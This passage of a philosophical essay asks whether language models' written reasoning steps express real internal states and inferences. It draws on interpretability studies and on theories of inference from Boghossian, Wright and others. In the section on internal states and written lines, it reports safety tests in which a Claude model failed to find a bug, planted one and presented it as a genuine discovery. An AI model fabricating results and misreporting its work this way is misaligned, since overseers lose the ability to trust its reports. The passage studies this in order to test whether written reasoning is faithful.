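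This view holds that models have internal states with content, that they use these states to work out answers, and that their written steps express them. There is now a good deal of evidence that models have and use such states, most of it from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their output. There is less evidence that the written steps express them.

### How to test an internal state for content

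On the theory that Mollo and Millière apply to language models, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong. Millière and Buckner use an example from grammar to explain how experimenters can check this. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, a model has to prefer "are" to "is", so it must track whether the subject is singular or plural.

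To find out whether a state carries this information, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that takes the values from one layer of the network and predicts "singular" or "plural". If it predicts correctly on new sentences, the state carries the information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers erase the information about grammatical number from the state, changing as little else as they can, and check how well the model still matches verbs to subjects. In a 2022 study that Millière and Buckner cite, this made a model worse at the task.

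These two tests can't show that a state is capable of being wrong. On this theory, that depends on the function training gave the state. But once we know what a state is supposed to track, the model's mistakes become useful evidence. Suppose a model writes "The key to the cabinets are". If the probe classifies the state as plural, and the verb changes to "is" when researchers shift the state to singular, the model probably made the mistake because its internal state misrepresented the subject.

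Researchers could apply the same procedure to the eggs. If a model answers 41, they could look for a state that represents the number of eggs before any broke as 46, change that number to 36, and see whether the answer becomes 31.

Goldstein and Levinstein use a broader set of five conditions, taken from the main naturalistic theories of representation. Internal states should carry information about the world, affect behaviour, take part in recognisable patterns of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five, so their conclusion doesn't depend on which of these theories is right. They set aside theories on which representation depends on conscious experience or is a basic fact that nothing else explains, because it is hard to say whether a machine could have representations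 if those theories were true. A philosopher who holds such a theory can accept all the experimental results and still deny that the states are about anything.

### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three tiers of understanding and link each to a kind of mechanism that researchers have found in networks.

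The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, which connects the many ways one thing can appear. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a feature (a direction in the space of possible internal states) that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, to descriptions that don't name the bridge, and to photographs. Only the Golden Gate Bridge produces its strongest responses, so it isn't just a feature for bridges or landmarks. The researchers then set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude usually says it has none, but this time it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

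The next tier, state-of-the-world understanding, connects concepts into facts. A model has it if "Marie Curie was a physicist" expresses a learned link between a feature for Curie and a feature for physicists, rather than just being a likely string of words. It can also include tracking a situation as it changes.

Principled understanding is at the top. A model reaches it by replacing a collection of memorised cases with a compact procedure that covers them all. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate it with a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The experiment's clock had 113 positions, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 126 − 113 = 13. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on part of the addition table. It soon got every training example right but did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy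 on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

When the researchers examined the network, they found that it had stopped relying on the memorised table. It treated each number as a rotation around a circle and combined two rotations using formulas from school trigonometry, such as

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b.

It then scored every possible answer c by how close it came to the combined rotation. In simplified form,

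score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

where each k stands for a circle on which every step turns k times as far. For 55 + 71, the right answer, 13, scores 1 on every circle. On the slowest circle, 14 scores 0.998, which is too close to tell the two apart reliably. On a circle that turns 20 times as fast, 14 scores only 0.44, but some numbers far from 13 score well. The network added the scores from five circles, and only the right answer did well on all of them. The researchers confirmed this account by disabling parts of the network. They could switch off the circuit (the set of connected parts that performs the computation) and measure what memory achieved alone, or keep only the circuit.

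This network computes answers to sums it has never encountered, so it clearly isn't a small version of Block's lookup machine. But a pocket calculator does the same without understanding addition. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network found its procedure by compressing examples, whereas engineers designed the calculator's. Their argument would then depend largely on the network's history, and the circuit alone wouldn't be enough for understanding.

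Beckmann and Queloz cite research suggesting that large language models also use several frequencies for ordinary addition, but they stress that the same models contain memorised passages and crude shortcuts, often working side by side. They therefore don't claim that models always work at the top tier, and they recommend asking which mechanism produces a given answer. A model might have a good circuit for subtraction and still get 31 in the egg problem from a shortcut.

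### Othello-GPT's board

The best-known evidence that a model can keep track of a changing situation comes from the board game Othello. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3 D3", without giving it a board or the rules.

In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves shows where players have put discs but not what colour those discs are now. Othello-GPT still suggested almost only legal moves. The researchers also withheld all games with a particular opening move from its training, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its suggested moves in those games were still almost all legal, so it can't have relied on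 memorised games.

Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square from the network. Simple probes, which use a single direction in the internal state, did poorly. More flexible ones got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong. A sceptic could object that a flexible probe finds patterns that the network doesn't use as a board. Beckmann and Queloz compare this to a climate model, which may contain no variable for jet streams even though an expert can find them in its output.

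Nanda and colleagues answered much of this objection later that year. They used probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Simple probes could then read nearly every square correctly. The network had been storing the board in a straightforward format, with each disc recorded relative to the player about to move.

Both teams also changed the board represented in the network's internal state. When they flipped a disc from black to white or erased one, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one. This is good evidence that the internal states carry information about the squares and that the model uses it. It also shows what a mistake would look like, since a model with a wrong internal board produces moves that fit that board.

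Later research suggests that Othello-GPT works out the board with a large collection of local rules rather than one consistent method. Millière and Buckner report that it seems to have learned a "bag of heuristics", in which the rules sometimes conflict and the network combines their results. One such rule might be that if someone has just played on a certain square and the next square holds a disc, that disc has probably changed colour. There is no evidence that the model uses its representation of the board to try out future moves before choosing one.

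The local rules are evidence against the idea that the model has grasped how Othello works as a whole. The model may still have an internal board, because a patchwork of rules can produce states that track the squares, and the interventions worked however those states arose. But a patchwork is more likely than a general understanding of the game to fail in unusual positions. Nanda and colleagues found that the model relied less on its board near the end of a game, and suggested that simpler shortcuts were good enough by then.

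Othello is also a very small world, with 64 squares that each have three possible states, and the list of moves determines everything on the board. In 2025 Yuan and Søgaard found similar internal representations of the board in larger and more recent models, so the result doesn't depend on one small network. Both findings are still limited to Othello, and Beckmann and Queloz warn against assuming that a model can track the open-ended, messy world that ordinary text describes.

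### Following variables and arguments

Written steps often introduce a symbol in one line and use it several lines later. In 2025, Wu and colleagues studied a simple version of this by training a transformer to follow chains of assignments in short programs. A program might set a to 7, b equal to a, and c equal to b, and the transformer would then have to give the value of c.

According to Millière and Buckner, the model learned to trace such chains in several steps, using particular attention mechanisms to carry information from one position in the text to another. The researchers' interventions indicated that this method followed the program's structure regardless of its variables and values. The model relied on shallow rules tied to particular content early in training and developed the general method later.

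The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to look up the value an earlier line assigned to a symbol and use it later, as it would have to if it wrote "Let N be the number of eggs" and then needed N. But the researchers supplied the assignments, so the model wasn't using steps it had written itself, and they trained it only on this task. Training on a single task favors learning a systematic method for it, while a model trained on ordinary text has learned many other ways to predict what comes next.

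Kim and colleagues found such a conflict in language models trained on ordinary text, also in 2025. The models had a general circuit for syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and it worked whatever the argument was about. However, knowledge stored elsewhere in the network could override it, especially when logic and belief disagreed. An example would be the argument that penguins can fly because all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The conclusion follows from the premises, but anyone who knows about penguins is inclined to reject it.

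The circuit may still be doing logic, since a strong belief can override a sound method. But finding the circuit in a model isn't enough to explain a particular answer, because the model may contain a general method for the argument and still base its conclusion on what it learned about penguins in training.

### From Dallas to Austin, and from spiders to ants

Some of the evidence comes from large commercial models. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin", they found internal features for Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" operating at the same time, so the model combined a two-step inference with something closer to an association.

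In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger set of such experiments on newer Claude models. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain does most of its work in separate specialised processes, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared space that many of them can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives planning where to go shopping as an example of consciously accessible activity, unlike adjusting one's posture. Gurnee and colleagues ask whether models have a similar set of widely shared internal states. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

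They looked for states that a model is in a position to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the internal state at one layer would affect the network's final state at the same token and at later ones. It averages this effect over 1,000 samples of text:

J = average of (change in final state / change in state at this layer).

Combining J with the network's method of turning final states into tokens gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. A state that lies far along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, across many contexts, to write "spider" at some point. The averaging is meant to separate this general tendency from effects specific to one text.

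When given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered "8", and the word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers used the lens and found "spider" in the middle layers. When they replaced it with "ant" and left the rest of the state unchanged, the answer became "6". They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The new answer ranked first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

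The swap might have worked only because the direction for "spider" already partly encoded "8". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by making swaps at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then works out the number of legs.

The researchers also split each intermediate state into the part the lens can read and the rest. The readable part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they held the readable part fixed. The readable part therefore has most of the influence on the answer, even though it is a small share of what the model represents about "spider".

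Another experiment shows why whether a model carries information and whether it uses that information need separate tests. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal state while the model read the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
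| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway (a French sentence had been added) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight such passages, the name of the language, such as "Spanish", appeared in the lens about equally often in every kind of task. It affected the model's output only when the model had to name the language or reason about it. When the model simply wrote more Spanish, it used other internal information, so someone reading only the lens would have misunderstood how it produced the text.

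The evidence is weaker for numbers, which the egg problem needs. The lens did show the intermediate results of a calculation in one prompt, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In Opus 4.5, 21 reached the top of the readout first, then 42, then the answer, 49, at successively deeper layers. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this order by activation patching, which copies internal states from one run into another. But in a test that swapped one country, month, animal or number word for another across 16 kinds of question, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. Models may handle small numbers outside the shared workspace, or represent them in a way that doesn't match the directions for number words.

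The lens has other limits. It can identify only concepts that have a single token, it lists concepts without showing how they are related, and some of its readouts make no sense to the researchers. Anthropic was also studying its own models, though the work received some outside scrutiny before it appeared. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, report several rounds of exchanges with Jack Lindsey about the study, which changed partly in response to their queries. Replication by an independent group would be stronger support.

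### From the internal state to the written line

These experiments mostly concern what happens inside the network before it writes anything. They support the view that written steps express reasoning only if the network's internal states also shape the content of those steps.

In one simple case, a model's answer did reflect its internal state. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens, which reads internal states as words, showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped in "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They also divided whole concepts into the part the lens can read and the part it can't, and swapped each separately. Swapping the readable part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest. They acknowledge that this result is partly built in, because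 the lens picks out states by their effect on words. Naming a sport is also much easier than explaining how one solved a problem.

Gurnee and colleagues removed the workspace by deleting, at each token, the ten strongest directions that the lens could read, except those for words the model was about to write. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text or find an answer in a passage. Performance on the GSM8K word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers think the model was writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold in its workspace.

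If they are right, the written step "3 × 12 = 36" serves the same function as a state for 36 inside the network would. This is a natural reading, but the result doesn't rule out the one Kambhampati's group would prefer, that the model benefited only from the extra passes, which could use states that the treatment left intact.

Gurnee and colleagues offer a reason to expect written steps to keep their ordinary meaning. A language model can act only by producing tokens, so it may be convenient for its workspace to hold intermediate results in a form already close to words, whereas a person's workspace also contains images and intended movements. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing tokens and reading them back could count as one way a model uses its workspace, although each token carries very little information.

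Researchers tested the connection between words and silent reasoning by interrupting Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asking it to reflect, and training it to reply with relevant ethical principles. They then gave it records of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted one in the code, and asked for a progress report without asking it to reflect. On a scale from 0 for openly admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real, the model's average fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after. When the researchers deleted the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the trained model's average rose to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25. Training the model to answer requests for reflection had therefore changed internal states that guided its behavior even without such a request.

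That is strong evidence that the states behind a model's words can also guide its behaviour. It doesn't show that the words describe the states at work when the model writes them. In another of the study's experiments, researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. While it was writing "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, at deeper layers, "seven". The calculation had content, but a reader given the copied sentence in place of written steps would have learned nothing about it.

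The written text can also be misleading. During a safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug, planted one and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" as it decided to add the bug, before its text contained any word related to deception. The lens could reveal this discrepancy only because the model had internal states with content, so the best evidence for those states is also evidence that the text can omit them.

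### Answers and beliefs

Even if a model has a state that stands for 36 eggs, it may not believe there are 36 eggs. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that beliefs and desires require dispositions to act as well as representations. For example, a person who believes there are 31 eggs left and wants 36 will buy 5. They think language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models' output is stable enough to be best explained by goals. Models' behavior in games is some evidence that it is, but doesn't settle the question.

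Beliefs are also hard to find with a probe. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that researchers had trained to tell whether a model represents a statement as true. On negations of the same statements, the probes did worse than chance. Millière and Buckner explain that the probes had probably learned to detect something that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia. A probe that classifies both "there are 36 eggs" and "there are not 36 eggs" as true hasn't identified what the model believes about the number of eggs.

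Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever gave a more direct argument for attributing beliefs to language models in 2025. If someone asks a chatbot how many eggs are left and it writes "31", almost everyone would say that it answered the question. We say the same of people without examining their brains, and our practice of recognising answers is reliable. Cappelen and Dever argue that we are therefore justified, at least initially, in taking the description literally. They add that answering makes sense only for someone who understands the question, has a belief about the eggs and intends to reply, so whatever justifies us in saying that the model answered also justifies us in saying that it has these mental states.

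One advantage of the argument is that it doesn't depend on the latest probing results. It also gives sceptics something to explain, since they usually still say that chatbots answer questions. But further evidence can defeat an initial justification. We would also say that Block's lookup machine had answered the question, until we learned how it worked. The mechanism therefore matters, at least because some mechanisms would give us reason to withdraw the description.

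Hattiangadi and Schoubye think there are good reasons to deny that models have the intentions that meaningful speech requires. If they are right, and if answering requires such intentions, then the chatbot didn't literally answer, however natural it is to say so. Cappelen and Dever would have to show that our everyday judgment about answers is more secure than those reasons. That judgment may be less secure for models than for people, since we developed the practice of judging answers among speakers who were alike in most other respects.

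Their argument would still not explain the written steps. A person can believe her answer to a question and give a sincere but mistaken account of how she reached it.

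## What makes a step an inference

Suppose a model includes these three lines in its steps:

- Every egg in the second box is cracked.
- This egg is in the second box.
- So this egg is cracked.

Two people could agree on everything that happened in the network while it wrote these lines and still disagree about whether it inferred the third line from the other two, because they have different views of what inference is. Some accounts of inference are broad enough to include what a bird can do, while others exclude all machines.

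### Causing a thought and inferring it

One thought can cause another without the thinker inferring the second from the first. In *What is inference?* (2012), the philosopher Paul Boghossian borrows an example from Alvin Plantinga. A man believes that he sees Aline, and the belief makes him drop his coffee. The coffee stains his shirt, so he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline helped to cause his belief about the shirt, but he didn't infer one from the other. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, because the cause produces its effect in the wrong sort of way.

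A step from one thought to another can fail to be an inference even without a detour like the one through the coffee. In another of Boghossian's examples, whenever a certain depressive thinks that he is having fun, he immediately thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought leads directly to the second, but he doesn't regard his fun as evidence of the suffering.

Something similar could happen in the egg syllogism. The word "cracked" in the first line might make "cracked" more probable in the third, much as "Curiosity killed the" makes "cat" probable. An experimenter could test for this by changing the first line to "Every cracked egg is in the second box". This uses the same words, but the conclusion no longer follows, since the box may also hold uncracked eggs. If the model still concludes that the egg is cracked, it is probably responding to the words rather than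 the logic, though it may instead be making a logical mistake, as people often do with arguments like this.

### The Taking Condition

Boghossian developed his account of what the depressive lacks from a remark by the logician Gottlob Frege. According to Boghossian's Taking Condition, a person infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it and draws it for that reason. She can be wrong that they support it and still be reasoning.

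He offers two further arguments for the condition. A mathematician ought to worry if someone shows that her premises only make her conclusion probable, but a scientist often doesn't need to. The difference seems to lie in how each takes the premises to support the conclusion. The condition also explains why nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but an ordinary person can't see that without going through the proof.

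"Taking" is harder to explain. It could be a belief that the premises justify the conclusion, but that belief seems too sophisticated for children. In Boghossian's example, Luke is playing hide-and-seek and sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree. He thinks that Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke is reasoning, though he may have no concept of a premise or justification. A simpler belief might be enough, such as "if every egg in the second box is cracked, and this egg is in the second box, then this egg is cracked". But adding this belief leads to a regress.

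### The Tortoise's regress

Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), imagined a Tortoise who accepts two premises from a proof by Euclid and challenges Achilles to make him accept the conclusion. With eggs in place of Euclid's triangle, the Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z:

- (A) Every egg in the second box is cracked.
- (B) This egg is in the second box.
- (Z) This egg is cracked.

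Achilles asks him to accept another statement:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise agrees and has Achilles write it down. He now accepts A, B and C, but he still doesn't accept Z. Achilles says that Z follows from these three, so the Tortoise has him write that down as well:

- (D) If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

The same thing happens with D, then E. Months later Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps.

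Carroll didn't state the moral, but readers usually take it to be that a rule of inference can't function merely as another premise. However many statements a reasoner accepts, she still has to move from them to the conclusion.

The Taking Condition faces a regress. If taking A and B to support Z means believing a further claim, C, we still have to explain how C helps the thinker reach Z. If she infers Z from A, B and C, the condition requires another taking for that inference, and so on. Boghossian considers treating C as a background belief instead of a premise. He objects that a premise differs from a background belief only because the thinker bases her conclusion on it, and basing is what the account had to explain.

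He also considers whether taking could consist in following a rule. But someone who follows the rule of answering every email immediately seems to need to know the rule, notice that an email has arrived and infer that she must answer it. Inference and rule-following would then each require the other.

When a model adds a line such as "this follows because the claim about the box applies to every egg in it", that line plays the same role as C in the regress. It may help a reader check the argument and may affect what the model writes next, but the model still has to get from the longer list of lines to the conclusion. Adding a justification therefore can't be what makes the move an inference.

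### Three replies to the regress

In his 2012 paper, Boghossian kept the Taking Condition and stopped the regress by treating following a rule as a basic notion that we can't analyse further. He admitted that this makes it difficult to see what natural process an inference could be, and that reasoning might then be as hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world as consciousness is.

In *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, Crispin Wright (2013) proposed dropping the taking condition. Suppose taking is a state that permits the move to "this egg is cracked". If it permits all moves of that kind, the thinker has to work out that this move is one of them, which is an inference. If it permits only this move, we have to explain how she came to be in that state. People can make endless new inferences of the same kind, so she would presumably have to derive each permission from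 something general, which is also an inference. Making the process unconscious doesn't stop this regress, because an unconscious system can't complete an infinite series either.

The regress would stop if a state could control the next thought without the thinker working out what that state requires. But then, Wright argues, she makes at least one rational move without taking it to be a good one, and we have no reason to deny that an ordinary inference could be such a move. He suggests that a thinker infers a conclusion when her only reason for accepting it is that she accepts the premises. Someone who believes in God partly because belief might benefit him, as in Pascal's wager, hasn't simply inferred that God exists. The thinker needn't also judge that her reason is a good one, just as a woman who goes to the kitchen because she wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge needn't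 judge that those are good reasons. A child or a clever dog can act for reasons without having the concept of a reason.

Wright's proposal stops the regress, but he acknowledges that he has no account of what makes something a thinker's actual reason, so the problem of the coffee stain remains.

In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) answered the regress while keeping the condition. He now thought that a person comes to take her premises to support her conclusion through intuition, a vivid impression that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. He also thought that a general state can guide particular actions without inference. A tennis player intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right, and does so without reasoning about each ball. In quick, everyday inferences the taking is tacit, like a practised user's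 knowledge of how to unlock a phone.

The tennis example is plausible, but it also gives Wright the exception he needed. If a general state can produce the right response without any inference, perhaps premises can also produce a conclusion without the thinker taking them to support it. Boghossian replies that without this taking, nothing distinguishes an inference from an association like the depressive's. Declan Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, thinks we can understand inference without the taking condition, and that the condition can't explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether there is another way to distinguish inference from association.

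### Rules built into the system

In *Inferential Transitions*, Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum distinguish inference from association by its sensitivity to logical structure. They agree with Carroll that a mind can't represent every rule it uses, and conclude that the basic rules must be part of how the mind works, so it can follow them without consulting them. A rule is built into a system if, whenever a thought fits the rule's "if" part, the system will produce a thought that fits the "then" part, unless something interferes.

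A bare inferential transition is a move between thoughts that meets three conditions:

- The thoughts have parts arranged as words are in a sentence.
- A built-in logical rule applies to them because of that arrangement.
- Nothing else is responsible for the move.

The rule behind an inference has to be general. A system that always goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" follows a rule, but the rule isn't a logical one because it applies only to rain and streets.

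Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also say how to tell this kind of transition from an association. Someone who learns that bananas are really red will stop inferring "it's yellow" from "it's a banana". But if she merely associates two thoughts, learning that they are unrelated won't break the association. To break it, she has to encounter each repeatedly without the other.

They cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues (2012) as evidence that people make such inferences unconsciously. Participants saw a statement of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds. The researchers then flashed p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for participants to notice, and this made q easier to process. When the researchers flashed q instead, p didn't become easier to process. An association between p and q should work in both directions, so the result suggests that participants had inferred q from p and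 the conditional statement.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are stricter about inferences that depend on what words mean. They count the step from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" as an inference only if the thinker also represents the fact that red things are coloured, and otherwise as an association. Brandom counts such steps as inferences without this requirement, and uses them to explain what words mean.

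They also define a rich inferential transition, which adds a disposition to endorse the move by thinking "this egg is in the second box, *therefore* it is cracked". A logician who rejects a rule in theory might still follow it automatically, making the bare transition but not the rich one. In their account, this endorsement replaces the explicit taking that Boghossian has in mind, and it needn't be conscious.

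### General procedures and the reasoning of animals

Nicholas Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, draws a broader distinction, based on why a computation reliably gives true results. A network that labels photographs may respond to certain images with "train". This works only because those images usually show trains, which has no bearing on how the network should label a cherry. Shea calls such a computation content-specific. His example of a non-content-specific computation is "All sparrows fly, Abe is a sparrow, therefore Abe flies", because the same procedure would work for any animal and any property.

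Non-content-specific computation doesn't require variables such as x, or even sentences. A program that compares a new situation with each of its stored memories also does it, if it uses the same formula every time. The category is therefore much wider than bare inferential transitions.

Shea applies the distinction to what the network represents, not to its underlying arithmetic. Every layer multiplies and adds numbers in a uniform way, so if the arithmetic counted, the photograph labeller would be non-content-specific too. He thinks basic networks mostly learn content-specific responses but can also learn general procedures. For example, one network with an added memory learned to identify who had played a given role in a story even when the answer went against the patterns in its training. Millière and Buckner regard the transformer that learned to follow variables as another clear case.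 They leave open whether it makes bare inferential transitions, partly because its internal states may not have sentence-like parts.

In 2019, Buckner proposed an even less demanding standard, a lower bound for inference that animals without language could meet. As Millière and Buckner describe it, a reasoner may use something like a mental map instead of sentences, and rules of thumb suited to its surroundings instead of logic. It can make a practical inference by judging that a new case resembles familiar ones. A bird that avoids a berry because it looks like others that made it ill might qualify, if it compares cases flexibly rather than just having a fixed response to one berry.

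The piping plover is a test case for setting the bound this low. It pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing this for a particular animal once it learns that animal is harmless. A frog, by contrast, will keep swallowing pellets rolled past it. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues that the plover reasons, because it combines what it sees with what it remembers. Boghossian replies that the depressive's thoughts also interact because of their content, and doubts that an animal could choose to think otherwise.

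### Applying the accounts to the egg syllogism

The table lists what each account would require of a model that writes the three lines about the egg. The "reversed premise" is "Every cracked egg is in the second box".

| Account | What the model has to do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking Condition (Boghossian) | Take the first two lines to support the third, and conclude for that reason | It concludes that the egg is cracked whether or not it takes the lines to support this |
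| Acting for a reason (Wright) | Conclude that the egg is cracked because it accepts the premises, and for no other reason | It gives the same conclusion after rejecting a premise, or changes it to please the user |
| Rich inferential transition (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | Make a bare transition and be disposed to endorse it | It makes the move but consistently denies that the conclusion follows |
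| Bare inferential transition (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | Apply a built-in logical rule to sentence-like representations | It draws the same conclusion from the reversed premise, or only retraining can break the link |
| Non-content-specific computation (Shea) | Use a procedure that works equally well for sparrows or invented objects | It succeeds only with familiar subjects |
| Lower bound (Buckner) | Use a flexible way of comparing cases or exploiting their structure | It succeeds only on cases it has memorised |

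The same result can count against inference on one account but not on another. A model that treats the egg as similar to other eggs in the box may answer wrongly when the premise is reversed, because it isn't following the logic. It would then fail the test for a bare inferential transition but could still meet Buckner's lower bound.

In the test with evidence, if a user writes that someone mislabelled the second box, a language model may withdraw its conclusion without further training. The model might be responding to the reason the user gave, or the word "mislabelled" might itself trigger the withdrawal. To distinguish these, experimenters would also have to vary the evidence, for instance by adding that someone has since corrected the label.

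Changing the written lines of a model's reasoning can provide evidence for or against the less demanding accounts, but it can't establish a bare inferential transition on its own. The lines have sentence-like parts, but the account of bare inferential transitions concerns the representations the model uses to get from one line to the next, so researchers would have to look inside the network.

Another difficulty is that stored knowledge can override the syllogism circuit researchers found in language models. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow a built-in rule to fail when another system interrupts it, but not when a contrary belief or desire within the same system interferes. Whether the circuit meets their standard may depend on where we draw the boundaries between systems in a network that training shaped as a whole.

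Taking is harder still to test for. Asking the model why it reached its conclusion isn't enough. Boghossian points out that even a person's answer to this question is only evidence of her reason, because her reason must have helped cause the conclusion at the time. Researchers might instead find an internal state that registers whether premises support a conclusion. If changing this state stopped the model from drawing the conclusion, that would be good evidence of something like taking. But Boghossian's condition is about what a person does, so automatic processes inside her don't satisfy it.

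Boghossian's 2018 account requires that we can hold the reasoner responsible for reasoning well or badly. He excludes machines in a single sentence, because we hold only their designers, builders or users responsible. No change to the written steps could meet this requirement, so such experiments can't settle whether a model infers in his sense. But he says that he is stipulating which notion of inference matters for his purposes and that a simpler notion may describe what machines do, so using the word in that simpler sense doesn't contradict him. Millière and Buckner note that if models have no beliefs or similar attitudes, they can't reason in the sense the demanding accounts require.

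### Following a form and seeing why it is valid

The egg syllogism is valid whatever its words refer to, and so is "Every dax in the second wug is fep; this dax is in the second wug; so this dax is fep." A computer can check a formal proof line by line from the shapes of the symbols, and if the proof passes, it is valid even though the computer doesn't understand what it is about. These examples count against the objection that a machine that responds only to the form of symbols can't reason, however good its conclusions are. They also count against Boghossian's view that reasoning works on the contents of thoughts, not on symbols.

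The objection also confuses two kinds of form. One is the particular sequence of marks in a line of text. The other is logical form, a pattern that sentences made of quite different words can share. The syllogisms about the egg and the sparrow have the same logical form but few words in common. Reversing the premise about the eggs changes its logical form but keeps the same words. A conditioned response is a response to the marks. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that sensitivity to logical form makes a transition an inference, so on their account it can't be a reason to deny that a machine infers.

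In ordinary English, recognising the logical form can itself require sensitivity to meaning. For example, an old kind of joke goes that nothing is better than a fresh egg, and a cracked egg is better than nothing, so a cracked egg is better than a fresh egg. The argument fails because "nothing" isn't the name of a thing, though the wording resembles a valid comparison of three things. A proof checker avoids this problem because someone has already translated the argument into symbols, but a model that writes its steps in English doesn't have that help. If the model can reliably reject new arguments of this sort, it must be sensitive to the role that "nothing" plays in a sentence, though it may still not know what an egg is.

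The remaining dispute is whether a reasoner must grasp why a form is valid or need only follow it correctly. In *Reconsidering the Epistemology of Deductive-Inferential Validity* (2008), Florian Demont argues that being justified in following a logical law is worthless unless one can also be justified in claiming that the inference is valid. A proof checker can't make or defend such a claim. A chatbot can write a defence if asked, but it may have learned the defence the same way it learned the syllogism.

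If we demand too much of this grasp, we will exclude much of human reasoning. Boghossian himself counts people as inferring when they see that their premises support a conclusion, even if they don't know which principle makes it so. He also argued in his earlier paper that it is hard to see how anyone could justify believing that such an argument is valid without making further logical inferences. If grasping the validity only meant accepting one more statement, the Tortoise could accept that statement and still refuse to draw the conclusion.

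A more promising approach is to treat the grasp as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why the egg syllogism is valid can explain what goes wrong with the reversed premise, for instance by describing a box that holds one cracked egg and one sound one. She can do the same for arguments that are new to her. Leibniz's blind thinker has such abilities even when he isn't using them, since he can stop and recall what his signs mean. A model may have some of these abilities and lack others, and experimenters can test each one separately. A philosopher who thinks that grasping validity also requires conscious insight will not accept any of those tests as sufficient.

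## Whether the written steps cause the answer

Researchers test whether a model used the line "3 × 12 = 36" to reach 31 by changing the steps and checking whether the answer changes too. A step is idle if removing or altering it doesn't change the answer, and post-hoc if the answer was in effect determined before the model wrote the step.

### Two routes from the question to the answer

The question can affect the answer in two ways:

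- question → answer
- question → written steps → answer

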